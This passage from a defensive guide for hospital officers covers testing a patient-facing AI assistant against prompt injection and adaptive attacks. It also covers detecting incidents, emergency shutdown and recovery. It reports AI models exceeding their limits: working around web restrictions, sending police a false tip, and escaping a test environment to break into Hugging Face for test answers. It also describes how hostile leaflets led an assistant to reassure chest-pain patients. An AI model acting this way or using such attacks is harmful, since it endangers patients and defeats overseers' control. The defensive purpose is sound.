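The formula for repeated attempts can also show how much a clean test proves. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that gives a clean test a 5 percent chance:

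(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no successful attacks, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. A supplier who reports no successful attacks in 20 trials has ruled out only rates above about 14 percent.

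A test that allows no failures can reject a good system. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300. If the test allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n* for *n* trials, so 475 trials with at most one failure give the same 1 percent bound as 300 trials with none. The same assistant would have only an 8 percent chance of failing this longer test.

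The trials must also be independent. If the red team runs 30 documents ten times each, and each document either always works or never does, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound is about 10 percent.

Repeating the test until the assistant passes also makes the result unreliable. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. If the engineers run the test ten times, with only trivial changes between runs, the assistant has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

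### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts

The bound applies to attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker who adapts searches for an attack that works rather than picking attacks at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always fools the assistant. A test of 300 random wordings has a 97 percent chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can succeed every time.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The published attack success rates for most of these defenses were near zero. The researchers repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, using both software and a contest with more than 500 people, and beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. They assumed an attacker with plenty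 of computing power, and some of their attacks used feedback that a stranger attacking the hospital wouldn't get, such as a filter's confidence score. Even so, the original near-zero rates were badly misleading.

Studies in 2026 found smaller but still large gaps between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on a small model. The highest attack success rate averaged 21.7 percent with fixed attacks and 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 percent of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had beaten the same filter 71 percent of the time in a different setup.

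Protections outside the model have done better. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. They used a weak model and a single attack template, and they say a stronger attack might still work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defense relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the replies let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks tried to extract secrets planted in advance, which code can presumably detect more easily than bad medical advice.

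Results from Google DeepMind show that the bound may not hold for a stronger attacker than the one tested. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents share notes while looking for attacks that would make a model take an action unrelated to its task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios, with each attacker limited to 150 attempts per scenario. The 3/*n* rule would put the bound at 3 percent of scenarios. A stronger attacker with the same limit succeeded in 13 percent, and in 34 percent when allowed up to 320 attempts. The actions were mostly harmless and Google had turned off its separate defenses, so these aren't rates of real harm.

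An automated attack can also fail because the tool never makes any initial progress. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attacking program that had nothing to learn from because it scored zero against most of the defenses it faced. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence that the defenses are robust. A CISO can check for this problem by having the testers also attack a copy of the assistant with its protections removed. If they can't beat that copy, their failure against the real one is only weak evidence that its protections work.

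### Who should attack and who should grade

In-house staff know the system and can test it every week, but many companies lack the skills. Half of the respondents to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* named a lack of internal expertise as a top barrier to securing AI. An outside firm has seen how other companies' systems fail, but it has less time and may want the hospital to hire it again. The quality of its work is also hard to judge. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the writing of specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority, which suggests that no satisfactory standard exists yet.

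Automated tools can run thousands of attacks overnight, and some companies approve changes on automated test results alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56 percent of organizations with autonomous agents let some changes go live this way or plan to within a year. The figure was 75 percent a month earlier, though a change in who answered could explain part of the drop.

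For now, the hospital should use both human testers and automated tools. According to Cobalt, 78 percent of security teams had seen purely automated tools miss a critical flaw. On some of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The human advantage may be shrinking, since Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks from human contests now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, while their AI attackers still get through. But those human attacks were old, and people working directly on a new model might do better.

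The team that built the assistant shouldn't grade it, because they want it released and tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. If they see the test in advance, they can also block its exact phrases without fixing the weakness. They should still try to break the assistant during development, since they know where it is fragile. Software shouldn't be the only grader either, because Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled too.

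### How often companies test, and what they fix

Surveys differ widely on how many companies test their AI. BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a Cobalt study in which 95 percent of firms had run penetration tests on their generative AI applications within a year. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 percent of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37 percent a year earlier. But IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) found that about 71 percent had not done adversarial testing, and only 16 percent used red teaming designed for AI.

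These figures can all be roughly right, because an "assessment" may be a questionnaire the supplier fills in, and a penetration test may cover the login page but never the model. The number of companies that attack their AI the way a real attacker would is probably closer to the IANS figure. Testing of purchased tools looks worse, as Lagonsin (2026) writes in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86 percent of organizations deploy suppliers' software without proof of security testing.

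Companies leave many of the flaws that testers find unfixed. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* draws on tests at more than 2,700 organizations. Testers rated 32 percent of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12 percent of findings overall. Customers had fixed only 38 percent of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21 percent a year earlier. The median repair time rose from 19 to 36 days, which Cobalt attributes to customers taking on harder problems. These companies paid for testing, so other companies may well fix a smaller share of their flaws.

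Cobalt's technology chief says that many flaws stay open because they are in the model itself, which the customer can't repair. The customer can still limit what the model can access. Executives may not know how slow repairs are. Cobalt found that 57 percent of executives said their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of the security staff who do the work agreed. The CISO should therefore ask for the retest result, since a closed ticket doesn't prove that the repair worked.

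### The hospital's test plan

The chief medical officer and the CISO agree on the thresholds before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

| Unacceptable outcome | Trials | Failures allowed | Upper bound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring a patient who has a dangerous symptom, or proposing a visit too late | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Showing a patient someone else's record | 300 | 0 | 1% |
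| Changing a booking without the patient's consent | 475 | 1 | 1% |

Every trial uses a different message or document. Suppose 40 patients a year with chest pain attach a hostile leaflet. If 0.5 percent of these attacks succeed, the hospital would expect one dangerous reply every five years. Lowering the bound on the success rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent would take another 600 trials. Nurses read all 600 replies about symptoms, which takes ten hours at one minute per reply.

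These numbers don't cover an attacker who adapts, so two testers from an outside firm also get five days and the design documents to attack the assistant. It fails if they get it to give a dangerous reply or reach another patient's record even once. A separate load test checks that urgent messages reach a nurse within the maximum safe waiting time.

### The first round fails

AI systems commonly fail their first round of testing. The news site CIO Dive reports that when the security company Zscaler attacked AI systems at 25 companies, it found critical weaknesses within minutes.

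The hospital's assistant never shows anyone another patient's record and changes only one booking without consent, so it passes both tests. But it gives 4 dangerous replies in 600 trials. In all four, the patient copies the leaflet's text into a message to ask whether it is true, and describes chest pain in words that aren't on the symptom list. The outside testers spend an afternoon refining this approach until it produces a dangerous reply in 11 of 20 attempts.

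The CISO uses the power to delay the release by two weeks. The CIO might argue that 4 in 600 is a small number and that winter has already started, but the outside testers' result shows that an attacker who put the refined wording in a popular leaflet could expect it to work about half the time on patients who copied the text.

The engineers restrict what the assistant can send rather than add the missing phrases to the symptom list, because patients will always find new ways to describe pain. Ordinary software now allows only fixed messages from the scheduling system and passages that clinicians have approved, and refers everything else to a nurse. The doctors first rewrite any passage that might reassure someone with chest pain. The change sends the nurses about 200 more messages a day, which together take five hours to handle.

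The repair takes four days and the second round of testing takes eight. Under new attacks, the assistant gives no dangerous replies in 600 trials, reveals no records in 300 trials and changes a booking once in 475 trials. The outside testers manage only to make it send a patient 30 confirmation texts, which is annoying but not dangerous.

The head of outpatient services accepts the remaining risk until March 31 and attaches both rounds of test results. The assistant launches at one clinic first, in line with the six agencies' advice to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases.

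### Who may override a failed test

If the repair had needed three months and patients were getting sicker in the phone queue, releasing a flawed assistant might have done less harm than waiting. Only the chief executive, who already settles disputes over the release, should be able to approve such a release.

The chief executive should have to sign a statement specifying which threshold the assistant missed and by how much, who could be hurt, why waiting would be worse, what will protect patients in the meantime, who will fix the problem, and when the permission ends. The CISO and the chief medical officer should attach their own opinions, and the test should stay on record as a failure.

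Having to write this down may lead the chief executive to choose a smaller release. The failed round involved only replies about symptoms, so the hospital could release the booking service and send every health question to a nurse.

### Testing again after a model change

In February, the supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version of the language model. The hospital can't assume that the new version is safer. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted one of the attackers in 13 percent of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82 percent, and 3.8 Flash in 77 percent. With 100 scenarios, the drop from 82 to 77 percent could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that 3.8 Flash improved on 3.7 Flash.

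The CISO's staff save every attack that has worked and run them all against the new version. Passing shows only that the old attacks still fail, so the red team also repeats the 600 trials on dangerous replies, using new attacks. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. A new tool, a wider permission or a major change to the hospital's instructions requires the full test.

If the supplier has to replace the model the same day to fix a security flaw, there is no time for 600 trials. A hundred trials without a failure would put an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate, so nurses should approve every reply to a health question until the longer test is finished.

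## Detecting an attack, stopping the system and recovering

Testing makes a successful attack less likely, but some attacks will still get through after release. When a server is hacked, security staff routinely find the intruder, shut them out, rebuild the server and restore the data from a backup. But an attack on an AI system can succeed without any intruder on a server. Even after engineers have repaired everything, some patients may still be following the system's bad advice at home.

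Suppose that by June the assistant serves about half of the group's patients and receives an average of 40 messages an hour. An attacker has stolen the passwords of a doctor who approves leaflets and a colleague who publishes them. At 8 a.m. on a Saturday, the attacker uses both accounts to change the approved passage on heartburn to say that a tight feeling in the chest is harmless. The assistant starts sending this passage to patients. The symptom list still catches anyone who writes "chest pain," but not people who describe it in other words.

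Ordinary security tools may well raise no alert. Both accounts logged in with the right passwords and had permission to do what they did, and the assistant retrieved an approved passage and sent it, as its designers intended. A hijacked agent looks much the same because it acts through a valid account. Thapa and colleagues point out that an attack can lead to a harmful action without directly compromising any single component.

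### What to log

Investigators need a record of each step between a patient's message and the reply.

| What to log | What it helps investigators find out | What it contains in the heartburn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including attachments | Whether hostile text came from a patient or a document they attached | Nothing unusual |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which replies relied on a bad document | The new version of the heartburn passage, in every bad reply |
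| Replies and ratings | Which patients need a call | The exact words each patient read |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | What the assistant did or tried to do | Normal bookings |
| Identity used | Whose access to cut off | Two staff accounts, both on a computer that neither person had used before |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Whether an update caused the problem | No change since May |

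Ordinary software should write the log entries, not the model. Each conversation needs a number that appears in all of its entries, or analysts will spend hours matching entries by time. The assistant's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends live monitoring, alerts for unusual behavior, and ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. Without live monitoring, logs help only after someone has noticed a problem another way.

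### Recognizing an attack

Suppose a monitoring program flags 90 percent of attacks but also 1 percent of harmless messages. An assistant that receives 40 messages an hour gets about 28,800 a month, so the program raises about 288 false alarms. If attackers strike once a month, only about one alarm in 320 is real, and the analysts will soon stop reading the alarms.

The program would raise fewer false alarms if it alerted the security officer only when it flagged a message and the assistant also did something unusual in the same conversation. If 2 percent of harmless conversations contain an unusual action, and the two signals are independent, false alarms would fall to about six a month. But the program would miss attacks that produce only one of the signals.

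Decoys produce even fewer false alarms. The hospital can create a fictitious patient whose record no legitimate request should open, and treat any attempt to open it as a probable attack. A decoy wouldn't have caught the heartburn attack, which never accessed a record.

A nurse or a patient may well be the first to notice an attack. Staff therefore need one number to call about any strange reply from the system, and the security officer who answers should be able to declare an incident without knowing the cause. In the heartburn attack, a nurse calls at 3 p.m. because a patient has repeated the new advice to her.

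### How long it takes to notice

Trellix, which sells security products, surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The CISOs said that detecting an insider incident took about seven hours and responding took another eight, according to *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). An insider incident involves someone or something with legitimate access, which a hijacked assistant also has.

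If the assistant receives 40 messages an hour, each from a different patient, and keeps answering through the 15-hour delay until the response is over, 600 patients need review. If the nurse stops it as soon as she notices, after seven hours, 280 patients need review.

In the survey, 95 percent of the companies had linked at least one insider incident in the past year, however minor, to an AI agent or other autonomous system. This doesn't establish that AI caused the incidents, that an attacker was involved or that anyone suffered harm. Most respondents include AI agents in their definition of insider risk, which probably raises the count. At companies that had insider incidents, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28 percent of the incidents, while careless or accidental actions by people accounted for 43 percent.

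The seven-hour figure may also be too optimistic, because CISOs can't estimate detection times for incidents that nobody has noticed. In the same survey, 63 percent said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools. The most common barrier to detection, named by 46 percent, was legal and privacy limits on monitoring.

Some incidents stay hidden much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, none involving an attacker, in which its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House because some of the websites belonged to government agencies.

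On July 18, an Anthropic model submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved murder, beginning "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover it (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The company told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

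Intrusion detection software had little to find, since agents with web access normally fill in forms. A random sample of the agent's work would probably have missed a single tip too. A list of every form the agent submitted to an outside website might have revealed it within a day. The hospital can similarly have someone check all of the assistant's rarest and least reversible actions each morning, and only a sample of the rest.

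Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had also been slow to find more serious incidents, in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The hospital deletes the full text of messages after 90 days, so after a similar delay it might already have lost some of the evidence.

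### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed that its models left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the break-in as the first publicly documented cyberattack that an AI carried out with no human directing it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. The agents entered through the software that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets but, as far as the company could find, didn't tamper with the public models. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts and discovered the break-in by connecting several of them. It closed the holes, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. It also changed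 its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff asked leading commercial models for help, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Using their own servers also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

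When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own five days later. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, and the models had searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity themselves, but Hugging Face had already begun containing it by the time the two teams spoke. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

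After gathering nearly 700 CISOs to discuss the incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommended preparing an open-weight model in advance and checking that it can analyze malicious code. The best-known candidates, including GLM-5.2, are Chinese, so the case against using Chinese models is weaker here than for the patient assistant. A hospital without the staff to run a model could pay an outside response firm to keep one ready.

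Another piece of advice is to rebuild from clean copies rather than try to work out everything the attacker did. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Alliance's post-mortem, explains in an article for SANS, a security training organization, that the agents had left test code all over the servers and responders couldn't tell it from hidden attack software. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Lee also recommends decoys such as fake passwords, because the agents' early probes each looked too minor to investigate and agents can't easily tell fake passwords from real ones.

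The Alliance's experts emphasize different protections. Gadi Evron, who led the work, wants companies to monitor agents' actions and decisions from within the agents rather than rely on outside monitoring or sandboxes. But Hugging Face couldn't have put controls inside someone else's agents, and it caught them through its own monitoring. SANS also points to familiar weaknesses, such as old credentials and accounts with too many permissions. A hospital should probably fix those before buying anything made for AI agents.

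Companies also have to consider that their own agent might be the attacker. The Alliance suggests rehearsing for this, and OpenAI's experience shows why. The company had to find out which outside accounts its models had entered and then notify the services' owners, which would have been very difficult without detailed logs.

The European Commission has also asked about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including whether they affected organizations in the EU, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *‘AI must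 remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests.

### Restricting the assistant or stopping it

At 3 p.m. on Saturday, the nurse in charge knows only that the assistant gave a dangerous reply. She or the security officer on duty can restrict the assistant without asking anyone. Shutting it down completely can also hurt patients, so the hospital should have several levels of restriction.

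| Setting | What still works | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings frozen | Replies, ratings and attachments | Appointments change for no clear reason, but replies look normal |
| Attachments blocked | Everything else | A hostile document is circulating |
| Messages only | Patients can write, and ordinary software forwards their messages to nurses, with listed symptoms first | A reply or rating is dangerous, or nobody knows the cause |
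| Everything off | The phone line | An attacker may control the servers or be reading the messages |

A partial restriction is safer than a full stop if the part that stays on is clearly unaffected, or if too few nurses are available to take every patient by phone. Ordinary software has to enforce the restriction. When in doubt, the nurse should choose "messages only," which stops the assistant from giving advice but keeps all patients' messages. The switch must also work when the assistant doesn't, which is presumably why the Cloud Security Alliance wants high-risk agents to have an "independent emergency shutdown."

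OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a current benchmark for how quickly a developer can stop a model. In OpenAI's research systems, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. The hospital's assistant receives 40 messages an hour, so a halt that took five minutes would expose about three more patients, whereas a problem that goes unnoticed for seven hours exposes 280. The hospital should therefore spend its money on detecting problems sooner. Stopping quickly matters more for agents that act thousands of times an hour.

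The next step is to revoke credentials, because an attacker can still use a stolen password after the model is stopped. The CISO decides which ones to revoke, and the CIO's engineers revoke them all at the same time so that the attacker can't use one to replace another. In the heartburn attack, these are the two staff accounts and any sessions still open under them. The doctor may be treating patients that afternoon and need their records, so someone has to check her identity in person and give her a new login. If the engineers can't tell which other credentials the attacker saw, they should replace more than they know were stolen, as Hugging Face did.

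### Looking after patients by hand

The head of outpatient services decides how to staff the manual work. The nurses can make 40 calls an hour, which is just enough for the new messages and leaves no time to call anyone who has already received a bad reply. In the 15-hour case, the 600 patients would wait indefinitely. Adding enough nurses to make 60 calls an hour would clear the backlog in 30 hours.

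At one emergency per hundred messages, about six of the 600 patients are in immediate danger, so the order of the calls matters, and the chief medical officer decides it. Patients who mentioned their chest, their breathing or sudden weakness are called first, even if the assistant's reply to them looks fine, because nobody yet knows which replies the attacker affected.

The nurses also need things that don't depend on the assistant, such as a printed list of clinic phone numbers, the week's appointments and a doctor-written list of questions for each dangerous symptom. The website should tell patients that replies will be slower and when to call an ambulance. The phone line has to stay open on weekends, and the earlier rehearsal showed that it didn't. Running one shift each quarter without the assistant would reveal problems like that and keep the nurses in practice.

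### Preserving evidence and finding the affected patients

The security staff need to save evidence before the engineers repair anything, but they should never leave a dangerous system running to do so. The CISO decides what to keep, which for the assistant means the logs, the document store, the hospital's instructions to the model and all the settings. The CISO should also suspend the automatic deletion of messages from the period of the attack, and ask the supplier to keep its own records and the exact version of the language model.

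Investigators may have to replay a conversation many times on an isolated copy to reproduce the bad reply. If a hidden instruction works 10 percent of the time, they need 29 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. Asking the model why it gave the reply is a poor substitute, because it can give a convincing but false explanation. Investigators who use another model to read the evidence should give it no tools, because a hidden instruction in the evidence could hijack that model too.

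The analysts then look for everyone the attack affected. In the heartburn attack, they find that 25 of the 600 replies used the new version of the passage. The nurses can call those 25 patients in less than an hour. If the log didn't record which passage each reply used, someone would have to read all 600. The attacker may have changed more than one passage, so the other replies also need checking until the chief medical officer decides it is safe to stop.

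Poisoning is harder to trace. If the urgency model learned from false ratings three months ago, any of the roughly 86,000 ratings it has made since might be wrong. The data scientists can run a clean earlier version on the saved messages, and nurses can review the messages that the two versions rate differently. If the versions disagree on 2 percent, nurses would review about 1,700 messages. The review will miss messages that both versions rate wrongly, but the poisoning didn't cause those errors.

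### Restoring the data and the model

The CIO is in charge of restoring the system, but the chief medical officer has to approve the repaired passages and the head of data science has to approve the training data. For the heartburn attack, the engineers restore the last version of the document store from before the attacker first used the stolen accounts, which may have been days before Saturday. Clinicians then approve again any genuine changes made since then.

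The engineers shouldn't restore the appointment calendar the same way after an attack on bookings, because going back 15 hours would also erase every genuine booking patients made in that time. They have to reverse the harmful changes one by one, and some slots may already belong to other patients.

If an attacker poisons the urgency model, the engineers can restore a clean version to use until the data scientists remove the false ratings and retrain the model. Restoring an older version of the rented language model usually won't help, so the engineers narrow its permissions or block the route the attacker used.

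### Whom to tell, and by when

The privacy official and the hospital's lawyers decide which notices the law requires. The main deadlines differ in both length and starting point.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organizations in important sectors, including health care | A warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice | National cybersecurity authorities |
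| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update | Financial regulators |
| US securities rules | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors | Investors, through a public filing |
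| HIPAA (US health privacy) | Health care providers, insurers and some others | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach | Affected patients; the US health department at the same time if there are 500 or more; local media if there are more than 500 in one state |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |

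The shortest reporting deadlines will often fall before anyone understands what happened. An organization covered by NIS2 that detects an attack at 3 p.m. on Saturday has until 3 p.m. on Sunday to send its first warning, so the lawyer on duty needs a draft prepared in advance. The first warning can be incomplete, as long as it doesn't present guesses as facts.

A company can't always postpone a notification deadline by not looking for a breach. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. In the heartburn attack, the hospital has to find out whether the thief also used the doctor's account to open patients' records. HIPAA generally presumes a breach when someone gains improper access to patients' data, unless the organization can show a low probability that the data was compromised. New York's hospital rule would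 also require the hospital to notify the state within 72 hours.

The hospital should also tell the patients who received dangerous advice, even though HIPAA doesn't require it, and should call them without waiting for a lawyer to approve a letter. If a regulator treats the urgency model as a medical device, device reporting rules may also apply. The hospital should notify the supplier if its model was involved, and any outside organization that the assistant contacted.

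### Turning the assistant back on

The head of outpatient services decides when to restart the assistant. The pressure to restart it will be strong by Monday morning, when the nurses are tired and the phone queue is long.

Before the restart, the CISO should confirm that the stolen credentials no longer work, that the engineers have closed the attacker's route, and that the red team has retried the attack and failed. For the heartburn attack, closing the route could mean requiring a physical security key to approve or publish a passage, so that two stolen passwords are no longer enough. The chief medical officer confirms that nurses have reached the 25 patients, or have sent someone to the homes of those who don't answer and may be in danger.

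The assistant can then return in stages, starting with bookings, while nurses approve its health replies for a week. Sometimes investigators never find the cause. The hospital could still restore bookings if the evidence suggests that only the health advice was affected. Nurses would then answer health questions themselves until the red team repeats the full 600-trial test.

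## Funding the work, reporting to the board and answering in law

It costs money to repair the assistant, test it again and have staff answer health questions in the meantime. The officers have to get that money from the chief executive and the board, who will want to know what it will pay for. If an attack hurts patients anyway, regulators and courts may ask what the officers and the board knew about the danger and what they did about it.

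### Two kinds of AI spending

An "AI security budget" can cover protecting AI systems or buying AI tools that help protect everything else. The hospital's red team is an example of the first, and a program that uses a language model to sort security alerts is an example of the second. If a board approves $500,000 for "AI security" without asking which is meant, its members may think they have paid to protect the assistant when most of the money went to sorting alerts.

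Companies seem to spend far more on security products that contain AI than on securing AI systems. Software Strategies Blog reports a forecast, apparently from Gartner, that spending on securing AI systems will grow from $1.5 billion in 2025 to $16.4 billion in 2030. Spending on security products that contain AI would reach $204.5 billion by then, over 12 times as much. That figure probably includes many ordinary products with some AI added, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

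Surveys often mix spending to protect AI with other AI-related security spending. KPMG's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) reports on 310 security leaders at US organizations with revenue of $1 billion or more. In October 2025, 70 percent of them put more than 11 percent of their security budget into "AI-related initiatives." A company could belong to that 70 percent without spending anything to protect its own AI. Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* describes a survey of 3,120 people in 20 countries by Thales, which sells data protection products. In that survey, 30 percent had a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The rest may still pay for it out of the general security budget.

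That general budget has been growing slowly. IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) found average growth of 4 percent, down from 8 percent in 2024 and the lowest in five years. In a more optimistic BCG survey, more than 80 percent of roughly 300 security leaders were raising their budgets into 2027, though they also had more to protect. The surveys cover different years and different people, so both could be accurate.

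Other companies' spending is weak support for a CISO's budget request because it doesn't show what the assistant needs. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* gives averages from a 2026 survey of large organizations by RH-ISAC, through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats. The organizations spent 3.9 percent of revenue on IT and 0.75 percent on security, and security made up 5.8 percent of the IT budget. These figures are inconsistent, since 0.75 is about 19 percent of 3.9. Perhaps different companies answered each question, or a few unusual ones distorted an average. A finance chief could use the inconsistency to challenge the request.

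Staff may be harder to get than money. In KPMG's survey, 74 percent expected their security teams to grow by more than a tenth within two to three years. But of the 650 CISOs surveyed in nine countries in July and August 2025 for Splunk's *The CISO Report*, only 16 percent expected to fill all their teams' skills gaps. About two-thirds ranked training current staff as the best way to fill them, well ahead of hiring.

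Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, also found that 78 percent had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with Hitch Partners' finding that only 13 percent of public companies had a dedicated leader for AI security. Some of Splunk's respondents probably counted small groups of people who also have other jobs as dedicated teams.

### Whether the money makes AI safer

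IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs about AI risk in April and May 2026. Those with mature AI security programs rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with low-maturity programs rated it at 7.8 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). A CISO could cite this gap when asking for money to strengthen a program, but both figures are CISOs' ratings of their own risk.

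But these are ratings, not counts of attacks. The same CISO described the program and judged the risk, so the whole difference could come from CISOs thinking well of their own work. The companies with mature programs may also have been safer to begin with, for example because they use AI for less dangerous tasks. The survey therefore can't show that a more mature program lowers the rate of successful attacks, though a good one very likely helps at least a little.

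Confidence about the next two years went with other things.

| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

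All five gaps between the groups are between 31 and 34 points, although Naidu (2026), in *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding*, singles out leaders' understanding as one of the clearest differences. Five separate causes of confidence would presumably not all matter equally, so gaps this similar suggest a common cause, such as a chief executive who takes security seriously or a tendency of cheerful people to answer every question positively. Mood explains the budget gap less well, because CISOs generally know whether they control their budget.

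The gaps are also imprecise. If 60 respondents were optimistic and 40 pessimistic, a 32-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

KPMG's survey comes closest to measuring an outcome. Among organizations with high security maturity, 22 percent reported no breaches, compared with 12 percent of those with moderate maturity. Respondents graded their own maturity, apparently with none choosing a grade below the middle of the scale, and the question covered all of security rather than AI. If each group had 80 organizations, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. But the true difference may be larger, because companies with poor monitoring miss some of their breaches, which makes the less mature group's results look better than they are.

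A better study would have one red team attack the assistants of many companies and compare its success rate with their budgets, staffing and reporting lines. Nobody seems to have published one. The hospital can at least compare its own tests from before and after the repair. Dangerous replies fell from 4 in 600 trials to none, but that could be luck. If the repair had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failures fell in the first round. However, the outside testers, who had succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts before the repair, also got no dangerous reply after it. The CISO can show the board both results and the cost of the repair.

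### A first-year budget for the hospital

All the prices and most of the hours in this budget are invented. The hospital's assumed labor costs per hour, including benefits, are $60 for a nurse, $100 for an engineer, analyst or data scientist, and $150 for a doctor or pharmacist.

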